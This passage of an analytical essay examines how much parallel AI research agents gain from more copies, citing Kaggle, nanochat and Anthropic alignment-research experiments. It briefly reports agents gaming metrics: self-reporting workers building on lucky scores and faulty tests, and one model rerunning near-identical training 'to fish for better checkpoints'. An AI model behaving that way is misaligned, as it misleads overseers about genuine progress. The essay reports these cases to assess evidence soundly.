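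Later work has clarified the cost of delay. For popular parallel methods, the known limits on regret used to grow with the number of pending results, Q, as a multiplier. Researchers could avoid this by first testing the settings with the greatest uncertainty, but that often wastes experiments in practice. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that one such method doesn't need this phase. For very smooth problems, and leaving out logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about

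**Q + √T**

With 100 pending results and a million tests, this comes to 1,100, compared with 1,000 for tests in sequence. With the same delay and only 1,000 tests, it comes to 132, compared with 32. A delay of 100 results therefore adds relatively little in a long project, but it can make up most of the total in a short one.

Delay also seems to do more harm when results have no noise. If the scores also vary smoothly, the total regret of a good sequential method stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Takeno and Iwazaki's limit for their parallel method still grows roughly in proportion to Q. They don't show that every parallel method has to lose this much, but the gap makes sense. A noiseless result can rule out many tests at once, so starting 100 more without seeing it is wasteful. If the results are noisy, the researcher would have had to repeat many of those tests anyway.

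### Idle machines and measured losses

When experiments run in batches, machines sit idle until the slowest run finishes, as they do in reinforcement learning. If run times follow an exponential distribution, with many short runs and a few very long ones, the slowest run in a batch of 100 takes about five times the average. Giving each machine a new experiment as soon as it finishes one would complete about five times as many experiments in the same time, but the program would choose each one without the results of up to 99 others still running.

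Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) argue in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* that it's better to keep the machines busy. Their method, Thompson sampling, uses the statistical model to draw a random guess at the whole pattern of scores, then tests the setting that looks best under that guess. Each machine gets a different guess, so the tests are usually varied without any imaginary results. Kandasamy and colleagues proved that, after a suitable opening phase, n tests spread over many machines are nearly as good as n tests in sequence, up to a constant factor.

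They then gave several methods two hours each on four graphics chips to choose the layer sizes of a small image-recognition network. Each training run took 4 to 16 minutes. The methods that waited for a whole batch to finish completed 56 to 68 runs, while those that started a new run as soon as a chip was free completed 80 to 105. Thompson sampling found networks with about 80 per cent accuracy without waiting, and 77 per cent in batches. Choosing sizes at random without waiting reached 76 per cent, slightly more than the 74 per cent from a batch version of Desautels and colleagues' method. That difference could be chance, since each figure is an average of nine trials.

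*tidyHEBO* (2026) measured how batching affects search performance when run times don't matter. On a set of test problems for planning experiments, the median performance score, where higher is worse, was 9, 10, 25 and 34 per cent higher with batches of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 tests respectively than with tests in sequence, though larger batches generally needed fewer rounds. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in a search for proteins, where testing up to 16 at a time took slightly more tests but fewer rounds.

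*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which uses a language model to look for surprising findings in datasets, took about eight hours to run 100 experiments in sequence. In batches of five, it ran 500 in about the same time and found no fewer distinct surprises. The losses in these tests are small, but the batches were also far smaller than the thousands of copies that a large developer could run.

### The economists' exponent

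Economists account for wasted parallel effort more simply, with the exponent λ in the equation that Ord gives. If λ is 0.4, 50 copies of a researcher do the work of about 5 (50^0.4). This example comes from the online discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which asks how much progress would speed up if AI took over AI research. The exponent applies only to the number of copies, not to their speed, so 50 copies that also thought 50 times as fast would do the work of about 250 researchers if experiments didn't hold them up.

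The person who used 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Other forecasters have considered values from 0.2, where a thousand copies count as 4 researchers, to 0.7, where they count as 126. One objection to the lower values is that a company with a thousand average researchers surely gets more done than one average researcher working four times as fast.

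Economic data can't narrow this down much. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of the effect and noted that they vary so much that its size is hard to judge. It's also unclear whether any of these estimates apply to AI copies. Human researchers duplicate some work because rival companies race for the same patent and keep their work secret. Copies inside one company wouldn't have that problem, which would raise the exponent, but their shared biases would lower it.

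A single exponent may not describe even one problem well. In the threshold search, running three tests at a time doubles the speed, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.63. Running 1,023 at a time makes the search 10 times as fast, whereas the same exponent would make it 79 times as fast. In Tao and colleagues' bandit problem, the exponent depends on how often the players share results: it is one half with one exchange, two thirds with two and three quarters with three. So a developer could partly control the exponent by changing how often its copies pool results. If Trammell is right that there is a ceiling on useful parallel work, the exponent would fall to zero once the number of copies reached that ceiling.

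### Which problems lose the most

The bandit results give Davidson's side good reason to expect that copies could run many ordinary ablations in parallel while losing little. The team needs only a handful of rounds if it can list the options at the start and the results are noisy enough that it would have to repeat each test many times anyway. Running experiments in parallel loses more when each result is clear enough to rule out many other tests, or when the total number of experiments is small compared with the number running at once.

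The theory is about choosing among known options, but researchers also have to come up with new ones. Suppose a failed run reveals an unexpected fault that suggests a repair nobody would otherwise have thought of. The team can't include that repair in its first batch, however many machines it has. If the repaired model then reveals another fault, the experiments have to run in sequence, even though no run needs the parameters an earlier one produced. Copies could shorten the sequence by guessing likely faults and testing repairs for them in advance, but only to the extent that they guess correctly.

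Amdahl's law implies that even a small amount of work that must be done in sequence can take up most of a project's time once the rest runs in parallel. Suppose a project takes 100 days when its one-day experiments run one at a time, with 60 days spent on independent tries at a rare success, 30 on threshold searches and 10 on a chain of discoveries. With 1,023 experiments running at a time, the independent tries take under two hours of machine time, averaged over many such projects. The threshold searches take three days and the chain still takes ten, so the project lasts about 13 days. If eight days of the chain were replaced by independent tries, the project would last about five days.

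## Measured returns to adding parallel research agents

During 2026, several groups gave research agents more chips, or added more agents, and measured how much performance improved. Meta published the most complete results in March, in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). It ran a research agent with different numbers of parallel workers for up to three days on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a dataset. The score is the percentage of other entries that the agent's solution would have beaten.

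### Eight workers and a shared pool

Each AIRA2 worker is a copy of a language model (Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in most tests) with its own graphics chip. A central program keeps a pool of all the solutions so far and their scores. When a worker becomes free, the program gives it one solution from the pool to improve or, 15 per cent of the time, two to combine. The program strongly favours solutions with high scores, and from a pool of ten it would pick the best 45 per cent of the time and the second best 27 per cent.

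The worker studies the data, runs small tests, fixes its errors and submits a new solution. The central program scores the solution on data whose answers the worker can't see, then adds it to the pool. Workers don't wait for each other, so eight workers complete about eight times as many experiments as one.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
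| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers, no shared pool | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight workers, reporting their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight workers, newer model (Gemini 3.1) | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four workers beat one by 13 to 16 points after three hours, one day and three days. Going from four to eight added 3 points after three hours, 0.6 after a day and nothing after three days. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the extra four workers may have helped a little or not at all. Eight workers with the newer model scored almost 10 points higher after a day, so the contests still left room for improvement. The newer model matched the older model's 24-hour score in three hours.

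Without the shared pool, eight workers improved quickly at first and then levelled off. They finished less than 2 points above a single worker, while eight workers with the pool finished 12.5 points above a single worker. But the workers without a pool did not retain their own earlier attempts and started each new solution from scratch. Eight separate workers that kept improving their own solutions might have done better, so some of the difference probably comes from building on earlier work rather than from sharing it.

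Pooling also depends on reliable scores. When the workers chose their own test data and reported their own results, eight of them did no better after a day than one worker with reliable scores, and they made no progress after that. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame lucky scores and faulty tests, which made weak solutions look good enough to build on.

They also compared eight workers with one after each had used 24 chip-hours. The eight scored 59.9 after three hours, compared with 56.8 for the lone worker after 24 hours. In principle, running experiments in sequence can't be worse than running them in parallel, so an advantage for the eight would mean that the lone worker made poor use of its earlier results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think it got stuck improving one kind of solution, while the eight had a more varied pool.

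The 3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, though. The paper reports larger gaps later, of 5.2 points at 96 chip-hours and 7.5 at 144. But each run reportedly lasted 72 hours, and one chip can't supply more than 72 chip-hours in that time, so it's unclear what the later comparisons mean.

### A formula for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores of one, two, four and eight workers. For N workers and t hours, it is

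**P(N, t) = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)**

The constants match the measured scores only if the logarithms are to base 10. For one worker after three hours, base 10 gives a g of 0.71 and a score of 41.5, close to the measured 41.3. Natural logarithms would give a score of 79.

For eight workers after three hours, g is 1.48 and the score is 59.6. One worker would need about 36 hours to reach the same score, so eight workers reach it 12 times as fast. The speed-up is more than eightfold because the formula includes the team's small advantage at equal chip-hours.

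The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the target score. By the formula, eight workers score 73.8 after a day, and a single worker would take 93 days to match that. The eight workers' measured score was 71.8, which by the same formula would take a single worker 41 days. A 2-point difference in the score therefore more than halves the estimated time. Neither estimate is reliable, because nobody ran a single worker for longer than three days.

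The formula also overestimates the gain from larger teams. It predicts a gain of about 4 points at 24 hours for going from four workers to eight, but the measured gain was 0.6. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which the score always approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, however short the time, so the formula can't show a ceiling of the kind Trammell expects, even if one exists. Taken literally, it implies that about 1.1 billion workers could beat 90 per cent of the other entries in three hours.

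It may be more useful for dividing up a fixed supply of chip-hours, C. The best number of workers is roughly

**N = √(2.631C ÷ 4.854)**

For 24 chip-hours, this means four workers for six hours. With 100 times as many chip-hours, a developer should use ten times as many workers and run them ten times as long. So even where extra workers help, some of the added computing power should go to running them longer.

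Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that the constant attached to the number of workers carried over to Gemini 3.1. They kept it fixed, adjusted the other two constants using runs with one and two workers, and predicted the scores of runs with eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points. The returns to extra workers may depend more on how the workers share solutions than on which model they use. However, people have published winning solutions to many Kaggle contests, and the models' training data may include them. A longer or wider search might then give a model more chances to reproduce a published answer, which wouldn't help with a problem nobody has solved.

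### One agent with sixteen chips

Karpathy's autoresearch, also released in March 2026, is closer to the work of an AI company. The agent edits the program that trains nanochat, a small language model, and tries to get the lowest loss from five minutes of training. It can change the model's design and training procedure, but not the data or the scoring. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the loss and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

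In Karpathy's first overnight run, about 20 improvements together cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11 per cent. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, quotes his view that the adjustments were real but not yet groundbreaking research. The adjustments included new values for constants in the training algorithm and even a new random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. He found the agents "cagey" when he gave them open-ended ideas.

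The original version runs one experiment at a time. SkyPilot gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 16 chips for the same task and let it run for about eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974.

SkyPilot says the agent reached its best result in 8 hours, nine times faster than the 72 hours it would have needed with one chip. But SkyPilot simulated the 72-hour run. At SkyPilot's rate for one chip, about ten experiments an hour, 700 experiments take 70 hours. The ninefold figure therefore seems to reflect only how many more experiments the agent could run. With one chip, the agent would see every result before choosing the next experiment, so it might learn more from each one and need fewer than 700. The true speed-up would then be smaller.

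SkyPilot's reported rate of about 90 experiments an hour doesn't quite match the total either. It gives 720 experiments in eight hours, which fits the number of valid results, but 910 submissions would be about 114 an hour. Both rates are well below the 160 an hour that 16 separate chips could manage. SkyPilot makes the open-source software that the agent used to manage the chips, so it has an interest in showing that more chips help.

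More chips also let the agent test several changes at once, often 10 to 13, instead of changing one thing and waiting for the result. It could, for example, try every combination of three values of one setting and four values of another, which can reveal settings that work well only together. It tested six model widths in a single round and saw that wider models did better up to a point. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one chip might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no gain and moved on. At 10 to 13 experiments a round, the whole search took roughly 54 to 70 rounds instead of 700.

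Most of the progress came early:

| Experiments | Main changes | Fall in loss | Fall per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Basic training settings | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 200 to 420 | Width of the model | 0.004 | 0.0018 |
| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| 560 to 700 | Training algorithm | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of settings | Less than 0.0001 | Almost none |

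Some of the later gains may have come from faster chips rather than better programs. Three of the chips were H200s and 13 were H100s. In five minutes, an H200 completed about 9 per cent more training steps than an H100. The same program scored about 0.005 better on an H200, which is more than the agent's total improvement over its last 500 experiments. SkyPilot notes that the score of 0.975 at the end of the third stage came from an H200.

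The agent worked this out for itself and began testing ideas on the H100s, then repeating the best two or three on the H200s. One setting sometimes did better on the H100s but consistently did worse on the H200s, probably because of the extra training steps.

The run cost less than $300, and SkyPilot estimates that about $9 of that went to Claude Code. At those prices, Claude Code could think much longer about each experiment before the thinking cost as much as the chips.

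### The same budget split among several agents

SkyPilot added chips, which increased its computing power, but Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the total budget fixed in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They gave one agent $20 or $40, depending on the task, or divided the same money among four agents that couldn't see one another's work. In a third set-up, four agents could read one another's solutions, and they periodically deleted everything except the best solution and started again from there. The table gives average results over three runs.

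| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four agents that share and forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated chip (steps, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Sliding puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| nanochat (loss, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Dividing the budget among four agents helped on three tasks but made no difference to the result on nanochat. Even there, the copies may have sped up the research. Each agent had only a quarter of the money, so if each had its own chip, the four probably matched the single agent in about a quarter of the time. Tan and colleagues don't report how long the runs took.

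The agents also stopped making progress well before they ran out of possible improvements. As their records of past attempts grew, they made smaller changes and thought less about each one. On the chip-programming task, single agents produced nothing new in 532 of their 763 turns, almost always because they decided they had reached the limit. One agent said this at 1,710 steps but later got down to 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

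To test whether memory was the problem, Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled on the rectangle puzzle and continued each run both with and without the agents' memories. Agents that kept their memories improved by 1.4 to 1.9 per cent over the next 30 proposals each. Agents that started afresh from the same best solution improved by 4.5 per cent working alone and 9.2 per cent as a team, at little more than half the cost. The results varied a lot between runs, but on average starting afresh was better in every set-up.

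A complete record did these agents more harm than good, at least once they had stalled, which complicates Davidson's picture of copies that learn from every experiment. Tan and colleagues deleted the agents' conversations and their files of old solutions together, so it's not clear which was harmful. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a stronger model might handle a long record better.

### Teams, roles and shared records

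Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (2026) found more benefit in keeping records. Their usual team has six agents that run experiments and three that analyse results and propose new ones. All nine can read a shared log of successes and failures, and they criticise one another's proposals before using chip time on them. If a line of work stops producing improvements, they discuss what to do and regroup.

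On nanochat, this team reached a loss of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the ordinary single-agent autoresearch needed 65. The single agent eventually caught up, with a loss of 0.9773 after 83 experiments against the team's 0.9777 after 71. In another comparison, both started from a program that the team had already improved, with the same list of failed ideas. The team accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a remeasurement of the starting program, and the single agent accepted none in 100. The single agent never tried the change that gave the team its first gain, so it had stalled before running out of possible improvements.

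Gao and colleagues also measured how much time extra chips saved the same team. An experiment took an average of 9.7 minutes with one chip, 6.4 with two (1.52 times as fast) and 4.4 with four (2.18 times as fast). By Amdahl's law, 28 to 32 per cent of the original time didn't shrink, which would limit the speed-up to about 3.5 times however many chips they added. Training took only five minutes, so the fixed part was mostly the agents' reasoning and file reading and writing. Gao and colleagues expect to shorten the fixed part by letting each chip start the next experiment as soon as it is free, as AIRA2 does.

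Adding agents without adding experiments gave mixed results. On nanochat, where a lower score is better, teams of two, four and nine all reached about 0.978, but a team of 14 did worse, at 0.9821. The largest team wasn't the best on either of two biomedical tasks, and on one of them the team of two did best.

The number of rounds may explain part of this. Gao and colleagues calculate that, with all the agents working at once, the nanochat searches would have taken about 26 rounds for two agents, 8 for nine and 4 for 14. Going from 26 rounds to 8 did not hurt performance, but the 14 agents had very few chances to act on their results. In practice the agents took turns, so some may have seen results from their own round. Most of the team sizes also had only one run on each task.

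Sharing mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On a task about communication between cells, agents that shared nothing scored 0.435, compared with 0.924 for the full team. On a drug toxicity task, the scores were 0.853 and 0.867, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. On nanochat, agents that shared nothing reached 0.9833, and so did agents that shared everything but had to stay in their initially assigned groups.

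*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents that were trying to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents worked separately, shared what they learned, or shared while each also had a different research role. In the full system, the lead agent can pass successful findings to any agent that might use them, but it may send an unsolved problem to only one other agent, to keep the whole team from working on the same fault.

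The table shows the final programs' running times in milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on four programs, and the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed on one of them in every set-up.

| Model and program | Separate | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, program 1 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, program 2 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, program 3 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
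| GPT-6 Astra, program 4 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, program 1 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, program 2 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, program 4 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone helped the stronger model every time, but it made the weaker one's programs slower in two cases out of three. Sharing with roles was best in all seven comparisons. If the three set-ups were equally good, it would come first in all seven only about once in 2,000 times. But Zhou and colleagues ran each set-up once and didn't give them equal computing power, so the roles may not explain all of the improvement. The results fit Trammell's worry that identical copies will think alike, and suggest that developers can reduce this problem fairly easily.

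### Many experiments and little progress

All of these agents had a clear score to improve and a working program to start from. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests of research agents cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test that Epoch AI tried in October 2026. The agent has to invent a new training method as good as one that human researchers described in a recent paper, which the agent has never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

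Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours, about five times what AIRA2's eight workers used in three days. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

When they got stuck, both agents repeated almost identical training runs until a run happened to score well. Fable 5 described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Such runs increase the number of experiments but provide hardly any information.

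Wider searches make this problem worse, even when an agent isn't trying to inflate its results. Gao and colleagues found that when only the random seed changes, the nanochat loss varies with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. If 100 copies each run an unchanged program, the best result will look like an improvement of about 0.0018, which is more than SkyPilot's agent gained from its work on the training algorithm. A thousand copies would produce a larger false gain. Gao and colleagues guard against this by repeating any small improvement with a new seed before the team builds on it, but the check uses up experiments.

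Newer models, which had probably seen the right answer in the human paper during training, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They tested only one invention and didn't vary the number of parallel agents, so we can't tell from their result how much more a larger team would have achieved.

Fable 5 did far better on a task with a clear target. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, models try to improve the training algorithm for a small language model. Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. It closed about 41 per cent in the first day, and the rest of its progress took nearly nine days. So a single agent can keep learning from its experiments for over a week if the problem suits it.

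### Separating duplication from difficulty

Returns shrank in most of these tests, possibly because the copies repeated one another's work or because they used up the easy improvements. Developers can reduce duplication by coordinating copies better, but that won't bring back the early rate of progress if the remaining improvements are hard to find.

Tan and colleagues found that fresh agents made more progress than experienced ones from the same solution, so difficulty can't have been the whole reason for the stall. But the average gain on the rectangle puzzle fell from 11.2 per cent after the team's history was first cleared to 1.7 per cent after the third time, so the problem was probably getting harder as well. The comparison varied what the agents remembered but not the number of agents.

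A better experiment would vary the starting point and the team size separately. On nanochat, researchers could start from the original program and from one that agents had already improved to a loss of 0.978. They would test teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents from each starting point, with each team running 640 experiments in total and pooling its results. If a lone agent gained less from the improved program than from the original, the cause would be difficulty. Difficulty couldn't explain a large team gaining less than a lone agent from the same program, because both would have had the same problem and the same number of experiments.

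The larger team might still lose because 64 agents finish 640 experiments in only ten rounds. The researchers would also need to test a single agent that designs 64 experiments at a time and sees no results until all of them have finished. It would have ten rounds too, but it could avoid repeats because it would know what it had already proposed. Duplication would be the likely reason for the team's loss if the single agent did better, and the shortage of rounds would be the reason if it did just as badly.

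If each experiment took six minutes, each run would use 64 chip-hours. Five repeats of every set-up would use about 3,200 chip-hours, not much more than Epoch AI gave each model. At the $2 an hour that SkyPilot quotes for an H100, this would cost about $6,400.

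## Anthropic's parallel alignment researchers and their shared forum

In each of two 2026 studies, Anthropic had copies of one Claude model work in parallel on alignment problems and share their results through a forum. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a single open problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August, Chen and colleagues had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The studies give some evidence on what a team loses when its members think alike or can't see one another's results. They can't show how much a larger team would gain, because neither systematically varied the number of copies.

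### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using judgements that are sometimes wrong. To study this, researchers have a weak model label the training data for a stronger one, and see how well the stronger model copes with the mistakes. Wen and colleagues used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. The data consisted of pairs of chat replies, and the labels gave the better reply in each pair. They scored each training method by

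**performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)**

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model is right 75 per cent of the time after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap.

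Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine copies recovered 97% in five days. The copies worked a combined 800 hours, and the chips and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each training run took less than two hours because Wen and colleagues chose small models to keep experiments fast.

The copies also put in far more work. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the copies' total. The people were tuning old methods, while the copies were free to invent new ones. So we can't tell from the study how long people would have needed to reach 0.97.

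The copies posted their findings to the forum and uploaded their code to a shared store. In early tests, Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of search tool with putting all the findings in each copy's workspace. Putting them all in the workspace worked best, because a copy could browse them and come across findings it wouldn't have thought to search for.

The copies could also learn from training logs, not only from scores. If a training run fails because its gradients blow up, an agent that reads the log can correct the settings and try again, while a search program that uses only the score may abandon the approach.

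### How identical copies lose variety

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine copies a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) or changing how much weight each training example gets. They also ran nine copies with no directions, which improved more slowly and finished lower. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the undirected team recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had, which puts it a little below 0.69.

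To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as data filtering and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then measured how widely the copies were spread across the families, using Shannon entropy. It is zero when every copy is working in the same family, and in general

**equivalent number of equally used families = 2^(entropy in bits)**

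Nine copies in nine different families would have an entropy of about 3.2 bits. The copies without directions quickly converged on a few families, while those with directions stayed spread out.

The copies would probably have favoured similar ideas without the forum, though reading it may have drawn them closer together. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before there were any results to share, the pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. More sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Copies that started from these ideas did much worse than copies given vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work in practice. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also attributes a lack of variety among ten parallel agents to identical prompts. The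 agents' proposals were only as varied as 41 equally common ideas.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often get stuck on different kinds of solution and finish with substantially different scores. The paper's remedy is to split the agent into several copies at intervals, give each one all the files so far but a fresh conversation, and continue from whichever copy does best. Over 13 tasks, this scored 44 per cent higher than taking the best of several separate runs with the same computing power.

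That finding also makes the April comparison less certain. Wen and colleagues report one team with directions and one without, and even two identical teams might have gotten noticeably different results.

### Lessons from small models

The copies had developed their methods on chat data, so Wen and colleagues also tested two of the methods on maths and code. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much weaker there.

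Wen and colleagues then tried a method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the copies' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while others had recovered 0.93 and 0.97. So the best method may still work on a production model. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out enough of what the model knew, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two replies.

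Small models can also make a good idea look bad. Ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed in the April study, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. A failure like this would mislead only one copy if the copies worked alone, but when they share results on a forum, it may put the whole team off the idea.

### Removing the forum

Chen and colleagues' teams tried 1,601 methods in August. Each copy read a survey of published work, chose a method, trained a small model with it for half an hour, and posted the score and code to the forum, where a leaderboard ranked all the results so far. For each benchmark, the teams measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that made no improvement on even a single benchmark scored zero overall.

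The best methods closed 26 per cent of the distance for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The teams beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas each copy had time for four attempts in that time, at about 1.6 hours per method.

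Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the system by rerunning the sycophancy search without some of them. The table gives the best score among the first 150 methods.

| What the copies could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature survey | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Without the forum, each copy had only the results of its own 30 or so methods and couldn't reuse the others' code. The score was about a third higher with the forum, which fits AIRA2's finding that workers do better with a shared pool.

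However, removing internet access seemed to raise the score by six points, as much as removing the forum lowered it. Internet access probably doesn't do that much harm, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran each version once, and say that repeated runs differ by more than six points. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of six points, researchers would need about 16 runs of each version to detect a six-point effect reliably.

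### Why variety mattered in April but not in August

The August copies also converged on similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. Their scores kept rising even though the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. They ran 21 teams of five copies each. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven started with one human idea shared by all five copies, and seven started with a different human idea for each copy. The teams with different ideas began with more variety than those with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits (equivalent to 3.7 families of methods) against 1.5 bits (2.8 families). But the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four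 per copy. In the second half of the search, all the teams were down to about 0.4 bits (1.3 families). The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

This may be because each August copy got a detailed proposal, while the April copies had to come up with their own ideas within a vague direction. The August copies had to implement their proposals faithfully, but could then change them or drop them in favour of whatever was leading. Wen and colleagues had already seen detailed ideas do worse than vague directions, though in that case Claude had written the detailed ideas.

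The obvious approach was also much better in August than in April. In April, the published methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that settled on a familiar idea had probably chosen a poor one. The August teams got good results by refining techniques that already dominated the literature. If the common approach is good, copies lose little by converging on it, and a forum can help them change course together. On two of the ten failures, the teams switched to a different type of training about halfway through, once it had begun to score better.

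Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the copies away from obvious ideas by having another model reject any proposal it rated too predictable. The best score rose from 23 to 34 per cent for sycophancy and stayed at 41 per cent for power seeking. In simulated conversations, however, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, while the new sycophancy method was worse. These were single runs too.

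The April result comes from a single pair of teams, and the August result from 21 teams working on one problem. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving each copy in the August teams its own vague direction and making it keep to that direction throughout.

### Gathering experience on a production model

In Chen and colleagues' 60-hour experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on a production model from the start, so it did not have to transfer lessons from small models. It trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. To keep each test short, Chen and colleagues let the agent change only the training data.

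The best of more than 50 solutions used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent had used the same kind of conversations to choose its solution, so the 65 per cent figure is probably a little high. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A single agent got dozens of results from a near-frontier model in two and a half days, which is some evidence that copies could gain experience at the frontier quickly. This was possible because the agent was adjusting a model that Anthropic had already trained, and testing a change to the original training would have taken far longer.

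### Could thousands of copies turn months into hours?

Wen and colleagues write that running thousands of copies in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. If 1,000 copies split the April study's 800 hours of work equally, each would work for 48 minutes, which may be too short to finish one training run. The table compares the April team with 1,000 copies working for eight hours, assuming that each copy spends all its time running two-hour experiments, one at a time.

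| | Nine copies in April | 1,000 copies for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 800 | 8,000 |
| Experiments | 400 | 4,000 |
| Successive rounds | 44 | 4 |
| Cost at $22 an hour | $18,000 | $176,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford the bigger team, which would get ten times as many results but have four rounds instead of 44.

Four rounds might be enough for much of the progress. In August, the teams reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of the search, after about eight methods per copy. A thousand copies might make the same progress in fewer rounds by trying many more methods in each round. But in both studies the methods became more complex as the scores rose, at least early on, which suggests that the copies were building on earlier results. The larger team would have to guess which combinations to try before it knew which parts worked.

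It would also need far more variety. If 1,000 copies split evenly across the eleven families from April, each family would have about 90. People can write nine vague directions in an afternoon, but writing a thousand would be much harder, and Claude's own list of ideas was skewed. Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a two-hour experiment costs about $44, but developers can't try thousands of ideas if each one needs a large training run.

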